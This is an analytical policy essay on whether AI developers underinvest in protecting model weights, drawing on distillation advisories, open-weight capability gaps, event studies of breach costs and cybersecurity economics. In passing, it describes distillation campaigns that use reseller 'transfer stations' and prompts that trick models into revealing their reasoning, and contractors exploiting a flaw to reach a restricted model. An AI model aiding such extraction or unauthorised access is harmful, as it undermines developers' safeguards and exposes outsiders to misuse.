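A thief might gain more from stealing research secrets than from stealing a model. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments and much less on the final training runs that produce their models, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A thief who knew which experiments had worked could skip many of the failures and use the knowledge again for the next model.

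But secrets of this kind also get out without espionage, because researchers talk, change jobs and work out what a rival must have done. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. A thief with only the secrets must also find the chips for a training run and wait for it to finish, while stolen weights can be used immediately.

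A state that wants to use a model against its enemies this year would gain more from stealing the weights, but one that wants to lead in AI five years from now would probably gain more from stealing the developer's secrets. If a developer protected only its weights, outsiders would still be exposed to the losses caused by the theft of its secrets.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

Stealing a model adds less if rivals can already copy much of what it does by training on its outputs, which is called distillation. The most detailed official account of this is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and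 they call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The advisory describes resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from, and prompts that trick models into revealing their step-by-step reasoning. The agencies say distillation has significantly shortened the companies' development times and cut their training costs. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

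The advisory has weaknesses. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but give no direct evidence that it ordered them. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the distilled data, but they offer no independent figure. They also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, months after R1 came out. China rejects such charges, and Uren reports that its Washington embassy called similar accusations the White House made in April "pure slander".

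Nobody outside the companies can say how much they gained from distillation. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and that analysts have neither the data nor the model. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer get by with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, thinks distillation contributed at most a little to Kimi K3 and credits Moonshot's own engineering.

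Stolen weights would still be worth more to a rival than distilled outputs. The White House concedes in a memo quoted by Defense One (2026) that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". A thief gets the whole model, possibly before its release, and can distil from it without limit. The agencies advise developers to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers, but a developer can't degrade the answers of a stolen copy. But distillation reduces the extra loss from theft and limits what better protection of the weights can achieve, because a state that fails to steal a model can still collect its answers.

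### Open-weight models a few months behind

If Lambert is right about Kimi K3, Chinese developers can come close to the leading models without stealing or copying much. Moonshot also publishes its weights for anyone to download. Critics of the market-failure case can reasonably question how much a thief gains by stealing a model that will have a free equivalent in a few months.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is certainly short. On 3 December, Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. On Epoch AI's general index, the average gap since January 2026 is four months. It seems somewhat longer for hacking. In October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, and in July AISI put it at four to seven, down from six to ten for most of 2025. IAPS's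 *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a think-tank memo, cites a British government estimate that leading Chinese open-weight models are about eight months behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an open-weight model matched one of Anthropic's June models on three new simulated networks.

The true gap may be wider than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although faults at the companies hosting the open models may have exaggerated the difference. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Predictions have also overestimated the gap. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario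 Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on several important tests, though these did not specifically measure hacking.

The objection shows that the loss would be temporary, but even a few months can matter a lot. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. A state that stole a model would take that time away from its targets.

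Lambert thinks the harm would have been fairly minor even if Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability, in July 2026. He also expects future models to be much more dangerous. If he is right on both points, a theft today would do outsiders little harm, and the first premise is mainly about models that do not exist yet.

### Whether security makes racing worse

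Better security could even harm outsiders by giving states more reason to race. If a lasting lead in AI were worth $100 billion to the country that won it and cost the loser $100 billion, then with perfect security each country would be $200 billion better off winning than losing. A 50% chance that the loser would quickly steal the winner's model and erase the lead would cut that expected difference to $100 billion, giving both countries less reason to hurry.

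A developer with a secure six-month lead can spend two months on safety testing and still be ahead, while one that expects thieves to catch up at any moment would risk losing its lead by waiting. A rival that has caught up by stealing a model may also race harder than one that is far behind and sees little chance of winning.

Nobody has measured which effect is stronger, and the answer probably depends on how close the race already is. If security does intensify racing, the resulting harm must be subtracted from the benefit of preventing thefts. That would weaken the case for spending more on security, but stolen models would still be just as useful for attacking hospitals or power stations.

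### Estimates in money

The available dollar figures mostly measure something other than the loss to outsiders. The largest is an FBI estimate, cited by The Cipher Brief, that Chinese intellectual property theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. It covers every industry, and some of the losses are sales that other companies gained. It matches the top of a range that a private body, the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, published in 2017 for counterfeit goods, pirated software and stolen trade secrets. Most of that range came from assuming trade-secret theft costs between 1% and 3% of national income.

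Training costs are easier to check, but they measure what a thief would save rather than what outsiders would lose. The $1,000 Firefox attacks show what an attacker would pay, which could be a tiny fraction of the victims' losses.

A direct estimate of the loss to outsiders would multiply the length of the thief's lead, the harm the thief does each month, and the share of that harm it could not have done with distilled or open-weight models. A lead of four months, $1 billion of harm a month and a share of one quarter give a loss of $1 billion. Ten months, $20 billion a month and a share of 100% give $200 billion. The evidence does not rule out either set of numbers. In the smooth example from the previous section, the developer spends $347 million. The social optimum would be $369 million with the low estimate, which means the developer underinvests by only $22 million, and $1,949 million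 with the high one.

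## What the developer itself loses from a breach

The second premise of the market-failure case is that a developer's own expected loss from a theft is too small for it to buy the protection that the total loss justifies. Because there is no known theft to measure, most of the evidence comes from breaches at other companies and the changes in their share prices afterward.

### How an event study works

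An event study estimates what a piece of news cost a company's shareholders. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so a breach that will drive away customers, bring lawsuits or help a competitor should lower the price as soon as investors hear of it.

The researcher first picks a window of days around the announcement. For each day, the researcher estimates the normal return, which is how much the share price would have changed without the news. The simplest assumption is that it would have moved with the stock market as a whole. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the normal return, and the sum of the abnormal returns over the window is the cumulative abnormal return. Here is an invented example of a company worth $100 billion that announces a breach:

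| Day | Actual return | Normal return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | −1.0% | +1.0% | −2.0% |
| Next day | +0.5% | +1.0% | −0.5% |
| Day after that | +1.5% | +0.5% | +1.0% |
| Total | +1.0% | +2.5% | −1.5% |

The share price rose by about 1%, but without the breach it would have risen by about 2.5%. The cumulative abnormal return is −1.5%, so the breach cost shareholders about $1.5 billion.

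One company's share-price change after a breach is weak evidence of the breach's effect, because share prices move for many reasons. If a share typically moves 2% a day for company-specific reasons, moves of about 5.7% over eight days are ordinary (2% times the square root of eight), and a fall of 0.8% would be undetectable. Averaging over 290 independent events reduces the typical error to about 0.33%, so an average fall of 0.8% can be distinguished from the noise.

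### What share prices show

In an early study, Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) examined breaches that newspapers had reported at listed American companies. They found only limited evidence that share prices fell overall, but a clear fall when intruders had gained access to confidential data.

Later studies used more events and chose them differently. The Council of Economic Advisers took every kind of cyber incident from a Thomson Reuters newsfeed. *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) covers only hacks by outsiders that exposed personal information. Vernon Richardson, Rodney Smith and Marcia Watson compared breached companies with similar companies that had not been breached, according to *To Catch a Breach* (Adkison, 2020). Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne separated attacks that companies announced from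 attacks they kept quiet about until someone else found out, as they explain in a summary of their work, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018).

| Study | Events | Window | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Economic Advisers | 290 incidents at 186 companies, 2000–2017 | Announcement to seven days after | −0.8% |
| Amir and colleagues, announced attacks | 143 attacks, 2010–2015 | One day before to three days after | −0.33% |
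| Amir and colleagues, hidden attacks | 47 attacks, 2010–2015 | One day before to three days after | −1.47% |
| Richardson and colleagues | 827 breaches at 417 companies, 2005–2017 | A few days around disclosure | About −0.3% |
| Kamiya and colleagues | 165 hacks, 2005–2017 | One day before to one day after | −0.84% |

The studies disagree partly because they cover different events. Kamiya and colleagues found an average fall of 1.09% when hackers took financial details such as card numbers, but no statistically significant fall when they took other personal information. Many earlier studies also included lost laptops and employees' mistakes, which probably worry investors less than a hack does. Wrong announcement dates can also hide a real fall, so Kamiya and colleagues checked each date against news reports.

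Findings also differ on whether investors have become more or less worried about breaches over time. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou reported in 2011 that the effect of breaches on share prices had shrunk, and suggested this was because investors had seen many companies survive them. The Council found the reverse in later data, with an average fall of 0.53% through 2013, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and 1.01% from 2014 on.

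Richardson and colleagues found that breached companies' share prices had caught up with those of their matched companies by the twelfth day, and that their later sales and profits were no different. Ordinary price movements over twelve days could easily hide a gap of 0.3%, but the sales figures also suggest no lasting loss. Newer findings are mostly similar. Schlackl and Pethig (2024), in *Reactions to data breaches that pose (no) risk*, conclude from earlier studies that breaches lower share prices but have no lasting effect on companies or their customers. Ford (2023) found only weak evidence that share prices fell after 45 breaches at British and other European companies.

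A few very large losses raise the average. The Council found a mean loss of $498 million per incident but a median of only $15 million. The credit-reporting company Equifax, whose whole business is collecting personal information, had a cumulative abnormal return of −41% in the seven trading days after it announced its 2017 breach.

Even a large breach can cost outsiders more than it costs the company. Hackers stole the details of about 56 million payment cards from the American retailer Home Depot in 2014. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) reports no decline in Home Depot's revenue after the breach was disclosed. The Council puts the company's losses at roughly $300 million and cites a credit union association's estimate that replacing cards and refunding fraud cost card issuers about $440 million. Richardson and colleagues conclude on a London School of Economics blog that breaches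 seem to harm the economy and private citizens more than the breached company.

Kamiya and colleagues found that shareholders lost $104 billion in 75 attacks, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. Recorded costs such as investigations and legal penalties explain only about 1% of that loss, and they attribute most of the rest to damaged reputation. But they included only attacks after which the share price fell or the company made further announcements, so some of the $104 billion probably comes from price falls unrelated to the attacks. They also had cost figures for only 21 of the 75 attacks, and for those 21, recorded costs were about 5% of the loss.

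### From customer data to model weights

Nearly all these studies concern customer data. Stealing card numbers harms customers, who may then blame the company. Model weights, however, are a trade secret, and the developer's customers may notice nothing if the weights are stolen.

The Council's data include only five cases of espionage or intellectual property theft. Share prices fell by an average of 6.32% in these cases, more than ten times the 0.56% for breaches of personal data. With so few cases, and shares that typically move 2% a day, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true average could be close to 1% or above 11%.

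One of the Council's case studies shows how late such a fall can come. Chinese hackers broke into the German solar panel maker SolarWorld about 13 times between May and September 2012, and took information on its costs, cash flow, production and legal strategy. For about 20 months, the company's share price did not reflect the theft. After US prosecutors announced charges in May 2014, its shares fell 35% relative to the market, a loss of €178 million. SolarWorld filed for insolvency in 2017, but the theft was not its only problem. Since before the charges, it had been accusing Chinese manufacturers of selling panels below fair value.

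Stealing a file by copying it also leaves the owner's copy in place. In 2014 North Korean hackers stole more than 100 terabytes of data from Sony Pictures, including unreleased films. Sony still had the films, and its share price rose during the attack. A developer whose weights a foreign state had copied could likewise go on serving its customers with the same model the next day.

The developer's later losses would depend mainly on what the thief did with the copy. A company could use it to sell a cheaper rival service and take customers from the developer. If an intelligence service used it only to find weaknesses in power grids, the developer would lose no customers and might lose almost nothing, while outsiders lost a great deal. Event studies of retailers and banks can't show which of these is more likely.

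### Thefts that investors never hear about

Customers and investors can't punish a company for a theft they don't know about. Intrusions can go unnoticed for years, and even a company that discovers a theft may not disclose it.

To work out when companies hide attacks, Amir and colleagues start from a model in which managers know about an attack but investors don't. Investors realise that a silent company might be hiding an attack, so they value it a little lower. This discount equals the chance that the company is hiding an attack multiplied by the average loss from a hidden attack. Managers who care about today's share price will stay silent if announcing the attack would lower it by more than the discount.

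In the month after the news came out, companies lost an average of 0.72% of their market value from attacks they had announced and 3.56% from attacks they had hidden. If losses from announced attacks are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss managers will announce, that largest loss is twice the average, or 1.44%. At that point, announcing and staying silent cost the same, so the chance investors assign to a hidden attack, multiplied by 3.56%, must equal 1.44%. Managers therefore announce attacks when investors already think it about 40% likely that one has happened.

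The 40% is rough because it assumes that hidden attacks that came to light resemble those that never did. Investors may have marked companies down for concealing the attack as well as for the attack itself. But the main finding, that companies hide their worse attacks, also appears when Amir and colleagues use damage estimates and a severity index instead of share prices, though with less statistical certainty.

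A developer could more easily stay silent about stolen weights than a retailer could about stolen card numbers. Kamiya and colleagues restricted their sample to breaches of personal information partly because US state laws require companies to tell the people affected. Weights are not customer records, so those laws would not normally apply. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose attacks that materially damage their business, but companies often argue that an attack was immaterial.

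If a rival used the stolen model to win the developer's customers, the developer would lose sales even if nobody discovered the theft. But it might then attribute the losses to the rival's good engineering and see no reason to spend more on security.

### American Superconductor

The case of American Superconductor is striking evidence that theft of a trade secret can ruin a company. The Massachusetts firm made the technology for controlling wind turbines and had built much of its business on supplying Sinovel, China's largest wind turbine company.

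On 7 March 2011 an engineer at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary secretly downloaded the company's source code, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Sinovel, a customer, had persuaded him to steal it and come to work for them. That same month Sinovel refused a shipment that was ready and would not pay about $70 million it owed for an earlier one. CNNMoney (2018) reports that American Superconductor's share price halved almost overnight, a loss of nearly $1 billion. The company eventually cut almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce.

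Investors were reacting to the loss of a major customer. American Superconductor began to investigate only afterwards, so an event study of the drop in its share price would have measured the effect of a theft that had not yet been discovered. The code mattered because it allowed Sinovel to do without its supplier. Sinovel had agreed to buy more than $800 million of products and services, and the U.S. Department of Justice describes the theft as a way to avoid paying for them.

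American Superconductor recovered little of what it lost. Crowell & Moring (2018), a law firm, reports that a US court put the company's losses above $550 million but, seven years after the theft, ordered Sinovel to pay it only $57.5 million.

A leading AI developer is less exposed in one respect, because it sells to many companies and individuals, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be its main customer. For a theft to hurt it as badly, many customers would have to switch to a service that ran on the stolen model or on later models built using it. American and European companies might refuse to use such a service if they knew where it came from, but a state could hide this by using the stolen model to train a new one.

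### Two breaches at AI developers

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*. OpenAI did not disclose the intrusion at the time, so customers and investors could not react to it. By March 2026 investors valued the company at $852 billion, and that valuation shows no sign of lasting commercial damage from the breach.

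The second incident became public much sooner. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used access meant for an outside contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. The group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release.

Anthropic's risk report in August described what may be the same incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks, and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

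Investors showed no sign of concern. They had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February, and they valued it at $965 billion in a later funding round, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Anthropic's revenue also grew, from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026.

Neither case is much evidence of what stolen weights would cost a developer. Anthropic's valuation rose, but growth this fast could hide a loss of tens of billions of dollars from the breach. Mythos's capabilities also impressed people, which may have raised the valuation while the breach lowered it. Still, the incidents suggest that a developer can have an embarrassing security failure without investors or customers punishing it enough for outsiders to notice. They also give some support to worries about detection, since an outsider had to alert Anthropic.

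### Stock listings as a possible test

Until recently, nobody could run an event study on a company that mainly develops AI models, because none of the leading ones had publicly traded shares. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, valued at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that OpenAI plans to follow in 2027. SpaceX, which owns an AI developer, went public in June, but its share price also depends on rockets and satellites. Google's and Meta's share prices depend even more on their other businesses.

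The listings do not yet allow a direct test, mainly because there has been no known theft. The closest event is the *Financial Times* investigation of 4 December into how easily hackers could break in. By then Anthropic's shares had traded for only 11 days, too few to establish how they normally move. On the first day alone they rose by as much as 34% and closed 17% above the offer price.

Even after years of trading, the loss from a single theft would be hard to measure from Anthropic's share price. If the shares typically move 3% a day for unrelated reasons, moves of about 5% over three days are ordinary, and a fall would have to reach about 10%, or $150 billion, to stand out. A loss of $20 billion would matter a great deal to Anthropic's security budget but would be too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements.

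### Whether a trillion-dollar developer has reason enough

The obvious objection to the second premise is that a company whose value rests on its models already has a strong incentive to guard them. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the Council's average fall of 0.8% would cost Anthropic's shareholders $12 billion, and the 6.32% fall for intellectual property theft would cost them about $95 billion.

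With the 20% initial risk and $90 billion outside loss of the earlier smooth example, the results for a developer worth $1.5 trillion are:

| Developer's own loss from a theft | Developer spends | Social optimum | Cost to society of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of its value | $390 million | $1,328 million | $1.8 billion |
| 6.32% of its value | $1,277 million | $1,822 million | $0.2 billion |
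| 6.32%, but only if the theft comes to light, which happens one time in ten | $335 million | $1,311 million | $2.2 billion |

If the developer expects to lose 6.32% of its value, self-interest alone leads it to spend most of what would be socially optimal. If a theft would halve its value, as happened to American Superconductor, the developer would spend about $3.8 billion, within 6% of the social optimum. But its spending can fall well short of the optimum if a theft is unlikely to be discovered. In the last row, the developer expects to lose only about $9.5 billion from a theft, while outsiders still lose $90 billion, because a stolen model can do as much damage when the theft goes undiscovered.

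The objection also assumes that a developer's value depends on nobody else having its model. The financial data company PitchBook doubts this in *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note written before the listing. PitchBook argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but that customers who have built Anthropic's coding tool into their systems find it hard to switch. If so, a thief with a copy of the weights would win few of those customers, and Anthropic would lose less from the theft than its share price suggests.

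Other losses could make up for some of this. A government might restrict a developer's products after a serious theft. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government flagged some of Anthropic's models as dangerous because of a disputed flaw, and that security experts disagreed about whether it was wise to take them offline. No theft was involved, but the episode came shortly before Anthropic tried to sell shares to the public, when such a dispute could be expensive. Developers may also care about harm to outsiders, apart from any loss of their own. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that many employees worry about catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which lets their directors consider people other than shareholders. It also warns that a stock listing could put that status under pressure.

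A developer with enough at stake could still misjudge the risk. In Kamiya and colleagues' model, a fully informed company with enough money has already chosen how much risk to accept, so a successful attack gives it no reason to change its policies. But after real attacks that exposed financial information, boards became 19 percentage points more likely to monitor company-wide risks than boards of similar companies that hackers had not attacked. Many had apparently underestimated the danger. A developer that never discovers a theft would not get this warning.

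## Evidence that companies in general underspend on cybersecurity

The argument that AI companies underinvest in security draws on an older claim that companies in general spend too little on cybersecurity. Over about 25 years, economists and computer scientists have developed good explanations for why companies might underspend, but showing that they do has been much harder. A researcher would need to know how much the next dollar of security spending would save the company and how much it would save everyone else, and studies of ordinary companies rarely observe either.

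### Why bad security can be good business

In December 2001, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson presented *Why Information Security is Hard*, which argued that poor incentives cause at least as much insecurity as poor technology. People often date the economics of information security to this paper, as Anderson recalls in *Security Economics*. His main example was fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. Anderson's general rule is to expect trouble wherever the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

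In this example, the American banks spent less on security than the British banks but also had less fraud, so spending is a poor measure of how secure they were. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, blame the staff of the British banks, who became lazy because they knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. Liability changed how well the banks used their money.

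Home computers are a clearer case of underspending. In 2000 the economist Hal Varian observed that people who would pay $100 for anti-virus software to protect themselves would hardly pay $1 to stop someone using their machine to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Also in 2000, according to *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram compared an insecure computer to a coal fire, whose owner does not pay for the harm its smoke does, and proposed tradable credits for security flaws.

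Vendors also have little reason to invest in security when buyers can't tell secure products from insecure ones, even if the buyers are the ones who get hurt. Anderson and Moore explain this with the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market. A town has 50 good cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones ("lemons"), worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer might offer the average, $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons remain and the price falls to about $1,000. Software customers likewise won't pay extra for security they can't judge, and often the vendor can't judge it either.

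Independent testing could solve this if the testers had the right incentives. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, the vendor pays for the evaluation and can shop around for the most lenient laboratory. Anderson found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of the about six disputed cases he worked on, although disputed cases are presumably worse than average.

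Buyers' inability to judge security is probably a bigger problem for model weights than for ordinary software. A bank that rents an AI model cannot see how well the developer guards the weights, and it might lose nothing if a foreign state copied them. It has more reason to ask how the developer protects the bank's own data.

### Small losses for the typical firm

The best-known evidence that firms have little reason to spend more is Sasha Romanosky's study of 12,000 incidents from a database that Advisen compiles for insurers. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), a typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly the same as a typical company's annual information security budget. Most incidents cost less than 0.4% of the firm's annual revenue. By comparison, eWEEK reports losses of 0.9% from online fraud and 1.3% from retail shrinkage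 (stock lost to theft or error).

Romanosky concluded that businesses "lack a strong incentive" to invest more in cybersecurity, and that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing", in which case the government need not push them. The second conclusion follows only if other people bear little of the cost of a breach. Romanosky counted costs that fall on the firm, such as investigating the breach, notifying customers, paying for credit monitoring and dealing with lawsuits, but not the time customers lose or the harm a foreign military could do with a stolen design.

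A firm that plans for the typical loss misjudges even its own interest, because a few breaches cost far more than the rest. Claims Journal (2020) reports that the research firm Cyentia found a median loss of about $200,000 but a mean of $19 million, with three losses above $1 billion. Suppose a firm has a 5% chance of a breach each year. Its expected loss is $10,000 if it uses the median and $950,000 if it uses the mean, which is the figure a risk-neutral firm would use. Neither figure fits any particular company, since the data combine small businesses with giants.

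Newer figures make the typical loss look less trivial. Cyentia's *IRIS 2025* reports that the median loss has risen 15-fold, from $190,000 to almost $3 million, and that an organisation's yearly chance of an incident has almost quadrupled since 2008. For organisations in the largest class, $100 billion and above, the chance fell by half. We would expect such a fall if very large companies had spent heavily and well on security, but it does not prove that they did. They still have incidents far more often than small businesses do.

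### Why surveys exaggerate losses

Many of the alarming totals for cybercrime losses come from surveys. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) shows how badly these can go wrong. If 1,000 people are surveyed from a population of 200 million, each represents 200,000 people. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national total, whether or not the claim is true.

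Errors in surveys of losses don't tend to cancel out as they do in opinion polls, because people can't report losing less than zero but can exaggerate their losses without limit. In a 2006 identity theft survey by the US Federal Trade Commission, the researchers discarded two answers from a sample of about 5,000. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated losses, roughly tripling the total.

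A bigger sample does not always make a crime survey more accurate. If a crime affects fewer people than typically lie or misremember in surveys, false reports will outnumber true ones at any sample size. Victims may also be more likely to respond. If half of victims respond but only a tenth of everyone else does, the sample will contain about five times as many victims as it should.

Florêncio and Herley's examples are mostly surveys of consumers, but surveys of companies also depend on unverified answers about losses that are rare and vary greatly in size. The UK government's *Economic modelling of sector specific costings of cyber attacks* still bases its estimates partly on an annual survey of businesses, along with a KPMG database of about 1,500 costs and published reports from Cyentia, IBM and others.

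Exaggerated loss estimates make security budgets look too small, which favours the view that firms underspend. Undetected theft has the opposite effect, because the estimates leave it out. The exaggeration probably matters more for consumer fraud, but for espionage the undetected cases could easily outweigh it.

### What security chiefs and boards report

*Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou, 2018) reports a survey of how companies decide what to spend on security. Firms spent more if they treated cybersecurity as part of their internal controls over financial reporting, if they worried about a large loss, or if they thought security gave them a competitive advantage. These are all selfish reasons to spend, which fits the theory. But the paper starts from the premise that firms have a "strong tendency"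 to underinvest, and the survey tested what drives spending rather than whether firms spend enough.

Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, most of them chief information security officers and most from large organisations. Outside government, 88% said their security budget had grown, and nobody said it had shrunk. Most said getting money was not a challenge. When senior managers refused funding, they often did so because they doubted the security team could hire enough people to carry out its plans.

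Slightly more than half of the interviewees thought their own organisation spent too little on cybersecurity, while 46% thought it spent about the right amount. Asked about their peers, 64% said that peers spent too little, 7% said that they spent the right amount, and 29% said that they spent their money on the wrong things, an answer the interviewers had not offered as an option.

The staff shortage may explain why a firm with money available still spends less than its security chief wants. But the shortage is itself partly due to a lack of money. One security chief lost a candidate to an employer offering $30,000 more. If skilled people are scarce everywhere, higher pay mostly moves them between employers, and neither fines nor subsidies would quickly increase their number.

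These answers deserve somewhat less weight because security chiefs have an interest in larger security budgets, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and found most of the participants. Many of the interviews took place soon after a highly publicised breach at the American health insurer Anthem, when boards were unusually willing to pay for security. Moore and colleagues call the findings exploratory.

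The executives' stated reasons for spending are more useful. Most said the main drivers were compliance with regulations and their own sense that the spending reduced risk, and few named customers' requirements. The hidden-quality argument predicts this, since customers who can't judge security are poorly placed to demand it. Only a few executives had used a numerical return on investment to set priorities, so most of these firms were not calculating their private optimum, even roughly.

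Boards of directors may be even less able to judge whether the security budget is right. In the interviews for *Inexpert Supervision*, a field study of how boards oversee cybersecurity, experts said that directors without relevant knowledge often ask superficial questions such as "How are we doing?" Some boards rely on the security chief, whom they are supposed to oversee, to teach them how to oversee security. Directors do now pay attention to cybersecurity. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Beyond the firewall* (2026), which draws on interviews with directors, security chiefs and regulators, describes cyber risk as a core concern of company governance. But this attention does not ensure that directors can judge the budget.

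### Mistakes and externalities

People use "underspend" to mean that a firm spends less on security than would be best for the people its breaches harm, or less than would be best for the firm itself. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, takes Romanosky's figures to mean that it often makes business sense to underspend on cybersecurity and just pay for the breaches. That is underspending only in the first sense, since the firm is serving its own interest. A firm may underspend in the second sense if its board doesn't understand the risk and fails to buy protection that would have saved it money.

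Suppose a safeguard would save a firm $500,000 a year and costs $300,000. If the board thinks a breach would cost only a fifth of the true amount, it will value the safeguard at $100,000 and refuse it. Better information would correct this mistake, but the firm still would not buy the same safeguard for $1 million, however much outsiders would gain.

There is fairly direct evidence of mistakes. Besides the superficial questions, Moore and colleagues mention a large European retailer whose board would not do more than regulation required. Like other firms with unsupportive managers, it had suffered no recent trouble from weak security, but that doesn't show it was secure. The finding that boards improve their oversight after an attack is also evidence of mistakes.

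The evidence for externalities is mostly indirect. Romanosky's figures suggest that many firms lose little from a breach, and some cases, such as Home Depot's, suggest that outsiders can lose more. None of these studies compares what a firm spends on security with what its breaches cost other people. Liu and Babar's *Corporate cybersecurity risk and data breaches* reviews 203 empirical studies from 12 disciplines on what makes companies vulnerable and how attacks affect them. Knowing both would not show whether another safeguard would benefit society more than it cost. Asking security chiefs whether they spend "too little" doesn't settle that question either, because they can answer yes while thinking only of the firm.

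### Project Glasswing and the benefits to other firms

Firms will also tend to underspend if their security work protects others who don't pay for it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) looks for such benefits from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The project gave a group of mostly large American firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in their own software and in open-source software. Mosk compared the number of flaws disclosed per month by each of 13 of these firms and 267 Chinese ones, which Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. The data run from six months before the launch to six months after.

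Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 120% more flaws once they had access, or about 36 more per firm each month. Flaws found by a firm's own staff rose from about four a month to 32. Relative to 26 large firms from other countries, the increase was only about 40%. That comparison stops in May because some of those firms may have gained access then too. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so users of the software probably gained some protection without paying extra.

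Other software companies may have gained too, because some outside researchers began looking for flaws in their code. Large vendors pay such researchers to report flaws, and the researchers now had to compete with the vendors' own AI. Mosk followed 7,237 of them. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers without that specialism, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors.

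Other vendors get this spillover for free, but it is small. Mosk calculates that the 981 researchers who had mainly worked on Glasswing code each reported about one fewer flaw there every two years. By the same calculation, each reported about one extra flaw to other vendors every three years, or roughly 340 a year in total, compared with about 62,000 a year disclosed across the industry. Part of the shift may also have begun before the launch. Outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled overall, mostly because of newcomers, even as these specialists reported fewer.

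Attackers exploited around 6.5 of the Glasswing firms' flaws a month within three months of disclosure, about as many as before. The share of disclosed flaws they exploited fell, mainly because more flaws were disclosed. These counts are too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall in the number exploited.

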